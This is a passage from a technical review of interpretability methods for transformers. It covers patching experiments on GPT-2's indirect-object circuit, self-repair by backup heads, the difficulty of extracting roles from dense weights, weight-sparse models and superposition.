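This margin averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. To knock out a head completely, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over many three-name sentences. If the margin falls, the head was carrying information that the right answer depends on. Setting the output to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's usual average.

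The choice of the second sentence determines what we can learn. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the S-Inhibition heads tell the Name Movers to avoid, the name "John" or the place where it first occurs. They patched these heads with their activity on sentences that changed one or the other:

| Position of the first "John" | Name unchanged | Name replaced at random | The two names exchanged |
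|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Reversed | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

The numbers are margins, and a negative margin means that the model scores "John" higher. Reversing the position lowers the margin far more than changing the name does, so the heads mainly pass on a position.

Wang and colleagues then patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads in the same way. Altering the position lowered the margin at least 88 percent as much as it did in the S-Inhibition heads. Altering only the name had less than 8 percent of that effect. Together, these two classes supply the position signal. But both were patched at once, so the experiment doesn't show that either class could replace the other.

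### Path patching and the IOI classes

A patched head can affect the answer directly or through any number of later heads, and activation patching lumps all these routes together. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time. Suppose we want to know whether the S-Inhibition head L8H6 affects the answer through the queries of the Name Mover L9H9:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, and save the output of every head in both runs.
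2. Run the original sentence again with L8H6's output from the three-name sentence, but hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record the query that L9H9 would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give L9H9 the recorded query, recompute everything after it, and measure the margin.

Because step 2 holds the other heads fixed, the change can't reach L9H9 through any of them.

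Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for attention heads that affect it directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on.

| Where the path ends | Heads found | What follow-up tests showed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Patching lowers the margin. The heads attend to the right name and copy names in over 95% of cases | Name Mover |
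| Output scores | L10H7, L11H10 | Patching raises the margin. The heads write the reverse of the name they attend to | Negative Name Mover |
| Queries of the Name Movers | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Patching all four draws the Name Movers' attention back to the first "John" | S-Inhibition |
| Values of the S-Inhibition heads | Four heads | Two attend to the first "John" and two to the word after it | Duplicate Token and Induction |
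| Keys of the Induction heads | L2H2, L4H11 | They attend mainly to the previous token | Previous Token |

A further search, on the keys of the S-Inhibition heads, added one Duplicate Token head and two Induction heads with less focused attention.

The classes therefore depend on attention patterns as well as causal effects. Wang and colleagues found Duplicate Token and Induction heads in the same search, with the same kind of effect, and separated them by where they attend.

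### Input swap graphs

Input swap graphs require fewer guesses than path patching, which required a new guess at every step about what a head might be doing. Each graph describes one component, and its nodes are inputs instead of components.

For a component $C$ and two inputs $x$ and $y$, we run the model on $x$ but give $C$ the activity it has on $y$. We then measure how much the model's predictions change:

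$$d_C(x, y) = \mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\ \|\ M(x;\ C \leftarrow C(y))\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's probability for each possible next token, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. We compute $d_C$ for every pair of inputs, connect the pairs with a small $d_C$, and run a community detection algorithm on the resulting graph. Inputs in the same community are interchangeable with respect to $C$, so whatever they have in common is a good guess at what $C$ passes on.

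On IOI sentences, the communities for the Name Mover L9H9 match the correct name almost perfectly, except for some sentences about a bone. If we swap only the head's queries, the sentences instead divide by the order of the two names. The S-Inhibition head L8H6 also divides them by order, and within each order by the repeated name. This agrees with the patching results, in which position mattered more than the name, and finding it required no specially designed sentences.

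The method also uncovered new behavior in L9H7, a weak Backup Name Mover, which sorts sentences by the typical gender of the repeated name. This sorting has no obvious use in the task. The graph for L5H9, one of the less focused Induction heads, had no clear structure.

We can then compare components by how they divide the same inputs into communities. Two heads score as highly similar if their communities agree, even if the heads are in different layers and write in different directions. In GPT-2 small and three other models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, this comparison produces a group of heads that sort sentences by the correct name. In GPT-2 small, the group overlaps with the known Name Movers. In the two largest models, many components match none of eight candidate properties, so their roles remain unclear.

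These groups are closer to roles than anything in the previous section, but they show only what information a component passes on, not how the model uses it. A Name Mover and a Negative Name Mover can both sort sentences by the right name. When a different name was fed to all the heads that sort by name, the probability of that name rose until the Negative Name Movers were included, then dropped suddenly.

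Communities can also be misleading. Suppose a component stores a number, but the only later step that uses it checks whether the number is even. All even numbers are then interchangeable, so we would wrongly conclude that the component stores only "even" or "odd". Measuring the full set of predictions helps avoid this mistake. When the graph for L9H9 used only the margin between the two names, its communities were much less clear.

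A further experiment compared these communities with clusters based on the component's activity. It replaced each component's input with another from the same group and measured the damage. With large groups, swaps within the communities did less damage than swaps within the activity clusters, but with small groups there was little difference. Intervention therefore finds some interchangeable inputs that clustering by activity misses.

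### Backup heads and self-repair

A component can matter even if removing it does little damage. The Name Movers are the standard example. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, removing all three lowered the margin by only 5 percent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a drop of 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, or 11 percent. Removing the Name Movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

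Such compensation, or self-repair, also occurs outside this circuit. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had trained the model to cope with missing parts, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. If a head directly adds 1 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.6, the rest of the model has repaired 40 percent of the loss. The model partly repaired the loss of many heads, including some in the last layer, which have no later attention heads or neurons to compensate for them.

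Something other than a backup must therefore do part of the repair. One candidate is the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the residual stream and can make the remaining contributions larger when one is missing. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two Negative Name Movers, which oppose the Name Movers, account for 39 percent of the self-repair in the IOI task. They reduce the score of a name that the model is about to predict, so they suppress less once the Name Movers are removed. This limits the damage but doesn't replace the Name Movers' function, so self-repair alone is not evidence of a shared function.

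Gong and colleagues looked for backups by measuring how much more a head matters after the main heads are gone. If $S$ is the removed set and $u$ the candidate, their score is

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z_S$ is the model's output scores without $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. A head that is equally important before and after $S$ is removed scores zero. With the three Name Movers as $S$, a known backup ranked above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

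No score based on a component's own activity and effects in the intact model can always find backups, because a completely idle backup looks exactly like a component that does nothing. This seriously limits grouping components by activity. The proof doesn't cover weights, which might still reveal that an idle attention head could copy names.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups are idle at all. Instead of removing a component, they changed its signal gradually. If its activity is $a$ on one input and $a'$ on a partner input with the opposite answer, they set it to

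$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The component is unchanged at $\lambda = 1$, neutral at 0 and fully reversed at −1. Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component's contribution to the right answer, $E$, changes linearly with $\lambda$: $E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$. A negative $\gamma$ means that the later component contributes more as the first component's signal weakens. A backup that switches on only in an emergency would instead be expected to do nothing until $\lambda$ falls below some level.

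The tests mainly used true-or-false questions in four language models, where 68 of 81 later components had a clear slope and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. The extra test values lay between those used to fit the lines, so other smooth curves might also fit. But if the lines are right, these heads always respond to the strength of the signal, and removing its source only reveals that response.

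The weights partly predicted the size of the response. Across the four models, the size of $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how well the later component's input weights lined up with the first component's output. The weights may therefore help to find components that compensate for one another, though this measure doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

### Why pruning does not reveal shared roles

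Networks often keep working after losing most of their heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review work by Voita and colleagues, who removed 79 percent of 48 heads in a translation model and lost at most 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score out of 100. (The review needs some care, since it also describes the Name Mover L9H9 as a head that suppresses the right answer.)

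It is tempting to conclude that the lost heads duplicated the remaining ones. But they may have done nothing useful on that test, or their effects may have cancelled out. To tell these cases apart, we have to remove components separately and together. Suppose a model's margin is 10 and we remove heads A and B:

| Relation between A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Both, minus the separate losses |
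|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Both are needed, one after the other | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Each adds half | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| They oppose each other | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first and last rows, the two heads share no function, and pruning both does no damage. Only the second row has a positive number in the last column, the pattern Gong and colleagues found for Name Movers and their backups.

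Even a positive number shows only that the heads are substitutes on the inputs tested. Duplicate Token and Induction heads might pass this test on IOI sentences because both can point to the first "John". But a Duplicate Token head couldn't replace an Induction head when the task is to continue a repeated phrase, because only the Induction head can find the next word.

### How stable circuits and labels are

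Intervention would be a poor standard for judging shared function if it gave a different answer each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether it does, using a task in which Pythia models copy a token from an earlier sequence. The study used common and rare words and drew three samples for each of five conditions. For each sample, it extracted a circuit from each of five models by deleting edges that hardly changed the output when patched, which gave 75 circuits.

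In the largest model, two circuits from separate samples of similarly common words shared on average only 38.5 percent of their combined edges, and circuits from words of different frequency shared 36.6 percent. Yet a circuit was about as accurate on another sample of similarly common words as on its own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. Exchanging the residual stream between common-word and rare-word inputs also worked almost as well as exchanging it between inputs of the same kind.

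To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the study trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Circuits for different rules shared only 21 percent of their edges, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

A single extracted circuit is a risky graph to use for role extraction, because a head's neighbours in it depend partly on which of several equally good edges the algorithm happened to delete. Repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs would be safer.

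Results for individual heads also depend on how their labels are defined. The study labelled heads by their attention, using fixed thresholds, and checked which labels were especially common among the heads shared by all five conditions. Under one definition, induction heads were significantly more common among these shared heads in the three largest models. When the study instead counted heads that attend from the last position to the answer token, those heads were significantly more common in every model except the smallest.

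One label can also cover different computations. Wang and colleagues classed both L0H1 and L3H0 as Duplicate Token heads. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, counted how often each head gave more than a tenth of its attention to earlier text when the current token had not occurred before. L0H1 did so for 1 to 4 percent of these new tokens, while L3H0 and the ordinary heads used for comparison did so for all of them. Balogh concludes that L3H0 attends to earlier text in general, and ranks it 50th of 144 heads at detecting duplicates.

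The case isn't quite settled, because when a word did repeat, L3H0 attended to the word's first occurrence 51 times as much as to a baseline position, and Yamagiwa and colleagues kept its Duplicate Token label after their own test on random tokens. The two heads may do the same thing on IOI sentences, which always contain a repeated name, and differ on text without repeats. In both studies, L0H5, which Wang and colleagues didn't include, is a strong duplicate detector.

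### Cost, replacement values and unnatural activity

Testing every head separately takes one run per head and input, which is manageable in GPT-2 small. Testing all pairs takes 10,296 runs per input, and swap graphs with 100 inputs would take about 1.4 million runs for its 144 heads. A common reply is attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every replacement from the slope of the margin $m$:

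$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Estimating the effects of patching takes only a few runs for all heads together. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between these estimates and full patching, and the two methods agreed on 95 percent of the top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60, so the estimates are less reliable for heads with small effects. They also miss idle backups if we calculate them only in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues compared estimates from before and after removing the Name Movers, they found the backups almost as well as with full removal.

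A harder objection is that the result depends on what replaces the original activity. Balogh removed four heads suspected of detecting repeated words and measured the increase in perplexity. When zeros replaced the heads' activity, perplexity rose by 14.3 percent on sentences with a repeated word and hardly changed on others, which suggests that the heads specialise in repeats. When average activity was used instead, perplexity rose by 9.3 percent on sentences with repeats and 13.0 percent on those without, which suggests that they don't. Balogh trusts the averages more, since zero may be far from anything a head normally outputs.

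Replacing a component's activity with its average can also be unnatural, and even real activity from another input creates a combination the network may never produce by itself. Any damage might then come from this unusual state rather than from losing the component's function. Ahmad and colleagues' scale partly addresses this problem by showing where zeros, averages and swapped activity fall between a component's normal and reversed signals. A conclusion that holds at several points in that range is less likely to depend on an arbitrary choice of replacement.

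An intervention shows what a component does on the task tested, but the component may function differently on other tasks. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes a stricter test of what a head does. The test moves a head's activity from a prompt that requires one operation to a matched prompt that requires another. If the head determines which operation the model performs, the model should switch to the first prompt's operation, and this effect should be larger than when the activity comes from a prompt with the same operation or the same answer. A head can fail this test even if removing it harms performance and restoring it reverses the harm, because the model may need a head that doesn't determine the operation.

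## Why dense learned weights break the graph definitions, and what can be saved

Interventions show what a component does on a task, but they require running the network many times. Much of the appeal of a weight graph is that it can be built without running the network at all. The main objection to this approach is that a trained network's graph may have no roles to find, because almost every possible edge is present.

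### Either all neurons match or none do

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives an edge from each neuron in the previous layer and sends one to each neuron in the next, so all neurons in the layer are structurally equivalent if we ignore the weights. Role extraction then returns the layers, which we already knew from the architecture. The looser definitions can't separate the neurons either, because structurally equivalent neurons are also equivalent under those definitions.

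If we keep the weights, we should expect no neurons to match. Two neurons with 768 incoming weights each match only if all 768 pairs of corresponding weights are equal. When weights come from a continuous distribution, the probability that even one pair is equal is zero. Bisimulation adds up the weights from each group and requires only the totals to be equal, but that also has probability zero for any given grouping. Since there are only finitely many groupings, the probability that any of them produces a match is zero too.

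Computers store weights with limited precision, so two weights can be exactly equal. But even if every pair had an independent 1 percent chance of being equal, the probability that all 768 pairs match would be $10^{-1536}$. Training could create matches that chance would not, but the three image classifiers that Boldi and colleagues compressed had none.

The usual ways around the dilemma are to delete weak edges, compare groups by their average weights, or train the network with few edges from the start.

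### Deleting weak edges

Thresholding keeps an edge only if the size of its weight exceeds some number $\tau$. This produces a sparser, unweighted graph to which all the definitions apply. However, the choice of $\tau$ is arbitrary. Suppose three neurons put weights of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.90 on the same input. A threshold of 0.20 separates the first two, which are nearly equal, and treats the last two as the same.

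The number of matches also depends heavily on the threshold. Take a layer with 768 inputs and independent random weights, so that there are no roles, and let $p$ be the share of edges that the threshold keeps. Two neurons then have the same sources with probability

$$\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)^{768}$$

| Edges kept | Average incoming edges per neuron | Chance that two neurons have the same sources |
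|---|---|---|
| 100% | 768 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 767 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 384 | About $10^{-231}$ |
| 1% | 7.7 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.22 |

As the threshold rises, this layer goes from a single role to no matches, and then back to many matches. Nearly all the matches in the last row are between neurons that have lost every incoming edge. A role extraction program would put these neurons in one large group, although all they have in common is that none of their incoming weights is large.

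When the threshold changes, results from methods that accept near matches change less abruptly, but the threshold still affects which differences these methods can detect. It is safer to repeat the analysis over a wide range of thresholds, using both the trained weights and shuffled weights. A group that appears at many thresholds in the trained network and has no counterpart in the shuffled networks is unlikely to be an artefact of the threshold.

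### How strong a role must be to show up

We can also keep all the weights and stop requiring them to be equal. In a weighted version of the stochastic block model, the weights from one role to another vary randomly around an average that depends only on the two roles. Roles can then exist in a dense graph, but the random variation can hide them. The recovery guarantees for neighbourhood pattern similarity assume that every role grows in proportion to the network, so they don't cover small roles.

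To see how small a role can be, take a square weight matrix of width $n$ whose weights vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the weights from $k$ neurons in one layer to $k$ neurons in the next have a raised average $\mu$. This adds a $k \times k$ block to the matrix, and the block's only non-zero singular value is $\mu k$.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out when such a pattern is visible in a large random matrix. If the noise has variance $1/n$, the pattern's singular value must exceed 1. Multiplying everything by $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ gives the condition for noise of any size:

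$$\mu k > \sigma\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mu > \frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{k}$$

Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays where noise alone would put it, and its singular vectors contain no trace of the pattern in the limit of large matrices. For $n = 768$, the pattern's singular value must exceed $27.7\sigma$:

| Size of the block | Average weight needed |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2.8σ |
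| 28 × 28 | 1.0σ |
| 100 × 100 | 0.28σ |
| 768 × 768 | 0.04σ |

Small roles are therefore the first to be lost. Above the threshold, a role emerges gradually. The squared overlap between the pattern's direction and the matching singular vector is $1 - (\sigma\sqrt{n}/\mu k)^2$. For a 10 × 10 block, the squared overlap is 2 percent when the block's average is $2.8\sigma$ and 75 percent when it is about $5.5\sigma$.

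The threshold applies directly to neighbourhood pattern similarity because the incoming part of the measure's one-step version is $W^\top W$, whose eigenvectors are singular vectors of $W$, and the fast algorithm keeps only the strongest directions. Including outgoing weights helps a little. If the same ten neurons also send raised weights to ten neurons in the following layer, the average raised weight required to reach the threshold falls from $2.8\sigma$ to $2.3\sigma$.

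This is discouraging for attention heads, because the classes in the IOI circuit have only two to eight members. In a 144 × 144 table of connections between heads, the connections from three heads to four others would need scores about $3.5\sigma$ above the rest. That figure is rough, because heads can't feed earlier layers, which leaves about half the table empty.

This limit comes from the method, though, which doesn't use all the information in the weights. The average of 100 weights has a standard error of only $\sigma/10$, so a program that checked every 10 × 10 block could detect an average of about $1.4\sigma$, but it would have to check about $3 \times 10^{44}$ blocks. If an experiment has already suggested which ten neurons belong together and which ten they feed, there is only one block to check, and an average of $0.3\sigma$ would be three standard errors above zero. The weights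 are therefore much better for testing a proposed small role than for discovering one.

### How trained weights differ from this model

The calculation assumes a few patterns plus independent noise. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of what training does to layer weights, uses the same noise as its baseline. The squared singular values of random weights follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has sharp edges. Under the theory, well-trained layers should also keep their full rank. An ideal graph with $q$ roles has rank at most $q$, so the roles in such a layer can't account for all of its weights.

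In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) compared the attention weights of 11 trained transformers with this baseline. In BERT-base, an average of 275 of each query matrix's 768 singular values lay above the estimated edge of the noise. These accounted for 86.5 percent of the sum of the squared singular values.

The count of 275 is only slightly higher than chance, so it does not mean there are 275 learned patterns. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise from the median squared singular value. With the standard formula, this puts the noise edge of a square matrix at twice the median, but in pure noise the true edge is about six times the median. By their rule, about 240 of the 768 singular values of a purely random matrix would lie above the edge, with 72 percent of the squared strength. The trained matrices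 do have more of their strength in the top directions than noise would.

Their experiments with removing directions are more informative. When they removed all directions above the edge from Mistral-7B, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 81.4 to 25.6 percent, about chance. This is unsurprising, since those directions have most of the strength. But in LLaMA-3-8B, removing 7,013 directions below the edge from the value matrices cut accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 66.0 to 25.4 percent, also about chance. Weak patterns in the weights can therefore matter a great deal, even though a spectral method would have discarded these directions as noise.

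A strong direction may have nothing to do with roles. In LLaMA-2-7B, Dewage and colleagues found one dimension of the residual stream with unusually large query weights in all 32 layers. A direction that most heads share doesn't help tell them apart. It is also the easiest kind to detect, because a pattern that covers the whole matrix can show up even when it is very weak.

A strong direction may not reflect anything the network has learned. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) follows a single attention layer as it learns to imitate a known target. The key matrix developed singular values well above the noise, but their directions matched the target no better than chance. The strong directions in the value matrix partly matched the target, but their singular values fell back into the noise as training continued.

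### Changing the weights without changing the function

Many different settings of the weights give a network with exactly the same outputs. A good measure of similarity should give the same result for all of them. Otherwise, the groups it produces partly reflect which setting training happened to reach.

Reordering the neurons in a layer causes no trouble, because it only relabels the nodes of the graph. Rescaling does. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ has no effect on the network's outputs, but it changes the neuron's one-step similarity to another neuron from

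$$s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}} \qquad \text{to} \qquad \lambda s_{\text{in}} + \frac{s_{\text{out}}}{\lambda}$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the inner products of the two neurons' incoming and outgoing weights. If these are 1 and −1, the similarity is 0. It becomes 1.5 with $\lambda = 2$ and −1.5 with $\lambda = 1/2$, so we can make the two neurons look similar or opposite without affecting anything the network does.

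Cosine similarity removes this effect, but not the effect of rescaling the neurons that send the inputs. Two neurons with incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we halve the first sender's output and double its outgoing weights, the weights become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine rises to 0.6. Scaling every neuron's incoming weights and bias to a standard length, layer by layer from the input, removes both effects. The correlation between two neurons' activity doesn't need this scaling, because multiplying either neuron's activity by a positive number doesn't change it.

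A further freedom is harder to remove. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* shows that we can sometimes reverse all of a neuron's incoming weights if other neurons compensate. The reason is the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x) + x - y$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ are never negative and the layer also has neurons that output $x$ and $y$. We can then replace a neuron with weights (1, −1) by one with weights (−1, 1) and adjust the outgoing weights of the other two. The network still computes the same function, but the cosine similarity between the replaced neuron and one with weights (2, −1) drops from 0.95 to −0.95. Comparing activity instead of weights doesn't solve this, because the new neuron is active only when the old one would have been silent. The replacement requires neurons that never switch off, so it is unclear how much this problem matters in practice.

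For one class of three-layer networks, the same paper gives a fast algorithm that decides whether two sets of weights compute the same function. But the algorithm compares whole networks and doesn't match individual neurons.

Attention heads have a different kind of freedom. A head's queries and keys affect its attention only through their inner products, so we can change the basis of both (the set of directions in which we express them) as long as the changes cancel. The same is true of its value and output weights. With an invertible matrix $U$ for the queries and keys and another, $V$, for the values and outputs, the changes are

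$$W_Q \to W_Q U^\top, \quad W_K \to W_K U^{-1}, \quad W_V \to W_V V^\top, \quad W_O \to W_O V^{-1}$$

As Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, only these changes and reordering the heads preserve the output of a standard attention layer, apart from rare exceptions. Each head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 of these weights, and the two change-of-basis matrices allow 8,192 independent adjustments to them. Comparing individual entries of two heads' query matrices is therefore meaningless, because the entries depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

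Most of the measures for heads avoid this problem. The composition score and MAPS use the products of a head's matrices, in which $U$ and $V$ cancel. The projection kernel compares the subspaces that the weights span, which a change of basis doesn't alter. Measures based on what a head writes to the stream and activation patching of a head's output are also unaffected. But query vectors depend on the basis, so a graph built from them needs more care.

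Many newer models, including the Llama family, use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Tran and colleagues prove that this greatly limits how the query and key weights can change without changing the head's output. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of independent adjustments falls from 4,096 to 64.

With rotary encoding, fewer changes to the query and key matrices leave the attention scores unchanged, which creates a new problem for measures that multiply the two matrices. The score between two positions depends on $W_Q R_{m-n} W_K^\top$, where $R_{m-n}$ is the rotation for the distance between them. The plain product $W_Q W_K^\top$ describes only how a position attends to itself. Two heads can have the same plain product and still attend differently to other positions, so a composition score should compare the rotated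 products at several distances.

### Trained networks compared with shuffled ones

Dense weights do contain structure that a graph method can find. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) represented networks as graphs, using the size of each weight as its edge weight. They split each graph into 12 communities and measured how much of each community's edge weight led outside it. They then repeated the measurement after shuffling the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.

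Six large image classifiers were reliably easier to divide than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. In smaller networks, the result depended on training. Layered networks trained with dropout were usually easier to divide than their shuffled versions. A medium-sized convolutional network usually was not easier to divide, unless training combined dropout with pruning (deleting small weights).

The task also affected how clearly a network divided. Some networks received two half-width images side by side. These networks divided more clearly, relative to shuffled versions, when the images were independent and the network had to add their labels than when both images belonged to the same class. Filan and colleagues had predicted this, because a network can process independent images separately.

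These groups are communities rather than roles. Strong connections between layers hold each community together, so it is more like a pathway through the network than a set of parts that do the same job. The graphs also leave out the signs of the weights. Still, the results show that a nearly complete graph can have structure worth finding, and the same baseline would work for roles. If a block model fits a trained layer no better than it fits shuffled versions of that layer, the roles it finds are probably not real.

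### Wiring and activity in a worm

Supporters of wiring-based grouping can also cite evidence from biology. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all their connections. In *Fibration symmetries and cluster synchronization in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Avila, Augusto and colleagues (2024) grouped the neurons that control crawling by the inputs they receive, forming an equitable partition based on incoming connections.

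In the worm's original wiring diagram, every neuron was in its own group, as in trained networks. The researchers then added and removed a few connections by hand, which produced many groups with several members. They kept each change within the 25 percent by which connections naturally vary. In simulations, neurons in the same group synchronised, as the theory predicts, although strong external inputs could disrupt this. The simulations treated all neurons as identical, so they are better evidence for the mathematics than for how a real worm behaves.

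*Symmetries and synchronization from whole-neural activity in C. elegans connectome* (Avila, Augusto and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings from eight living worms. The researchers clustered the neurons for crawling backwards by how closely their activity was synchronised. A program then found the fewest wiring changes that would give the neurons in each cluster matching inputs. As a check, they shuffled the neurons' labels 1,000 times and accepted a result only if more than 95 percent of the shuffled versions did worse.

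This suggests that the wiring and the activity are related, since arbitrary clusters of the same sizes would usually have fitted the wiring less well. But the researchers grouped the neurons by their activity and changed the wiring to fit those groups, so the study doesn't show that wiring alone can predict which neurons act together. They also chose the clustering with the lowest p-value from several candidates, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

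The comparison with artificial networks is limited because most pairs of neurons in the worm have no direct connection, so which connections exist is informative in a way that it isn't in a fully connected layer. Natural variation also gives biologists an independent reason to choose a particular tolerance. Training copies of a network from different random starting points could provide something similar, but researchers would first have to match components across the copies.

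### Training networks with few connections

Artificial networks can also be made sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

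They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

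This largely removes the dilemma, because an absent edge has a weight of exactly zero and leaving it out of the graph changes nothing. Thresholding a dense network, by contrast, discards weights that the network uses. Matches are also unlikely to arise by chance. Gao and colleagues kept at least four non-zero weights for each neuron, and most of their models were 2,048 wide. Two neurons that each read from four random positions would share all four about once in 700 billion pairs.

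Gao and colleagues also came across the kind of redundancy that role extraction is supposed to find. In a model that counts nested brackets, two successive attention layers write almost the same signal to the same place in the residual stream. Setting the later signal to zero increased the model's average error by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal increased the error by only 0.0007. The later layer therefore mostly repeats the earlier one, and one of its heads works in essentially the same way. They found this by inspecting the circuit and did not run role extraction.

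Single weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to describe the texts where the removal made a difference. They counted a weight as interpretable only if the description reliably held on new text. In two sparse models, 15 and 9.6 percent of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still lacked a simple description of this kind.

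Sparse activity doesn't benefit a graph in the way sparse weights do. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same performance, but its weight matrices remained dense.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models with comparable abilities. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as an open problem.

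The simple circuits may also leave out part of what the model does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues accept that their test is imperfect. A stricter standard requires any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable, and their circuits meet it only on some tasks.

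Roles found in a sparse model also describe only that model, not the dense models people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The dense model therefore uses similar information, but the experiment doesn't show which of its components share a role.

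## Whether neurons and heads are the right nodes

Training a network to have few connections makes its graph easier to read, but this doesn't help if the nodes are the wrong units. Most role extraction methods put each node in one group. But a neuron or head may perform several functions, and several neurons or heads may share one function. In that case, no grouping of neurons and heads would be right, however good the similarity measure.

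### Three features in two neurons

Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Take three features of a text, A, B and C, and two neurons without an activation function, so that their activity can be negative. When a feature is present, it adds these amounts to the neurons' activity:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 |
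| B | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Drawn as arrows in a plane, the rows point 120 degrees apart. Three later neurons, one for each feature, use the same rows as their incoming weights. On a text that contains only A, the later neuron for A receives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 1. The later neurons for B and C each receive 0.71 × (−0.97) + 0.71 × 0.26 = −0.5, although neither feature is present.

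This −0.5 is interference. If the readers use ReLU, they turn it into zero, so the output is correct when only one feature is present. On a text with both A and B, the readers for A and B each receive 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so both features appear at half strength. On a text with all three features, each reader receives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so none of the features appears.

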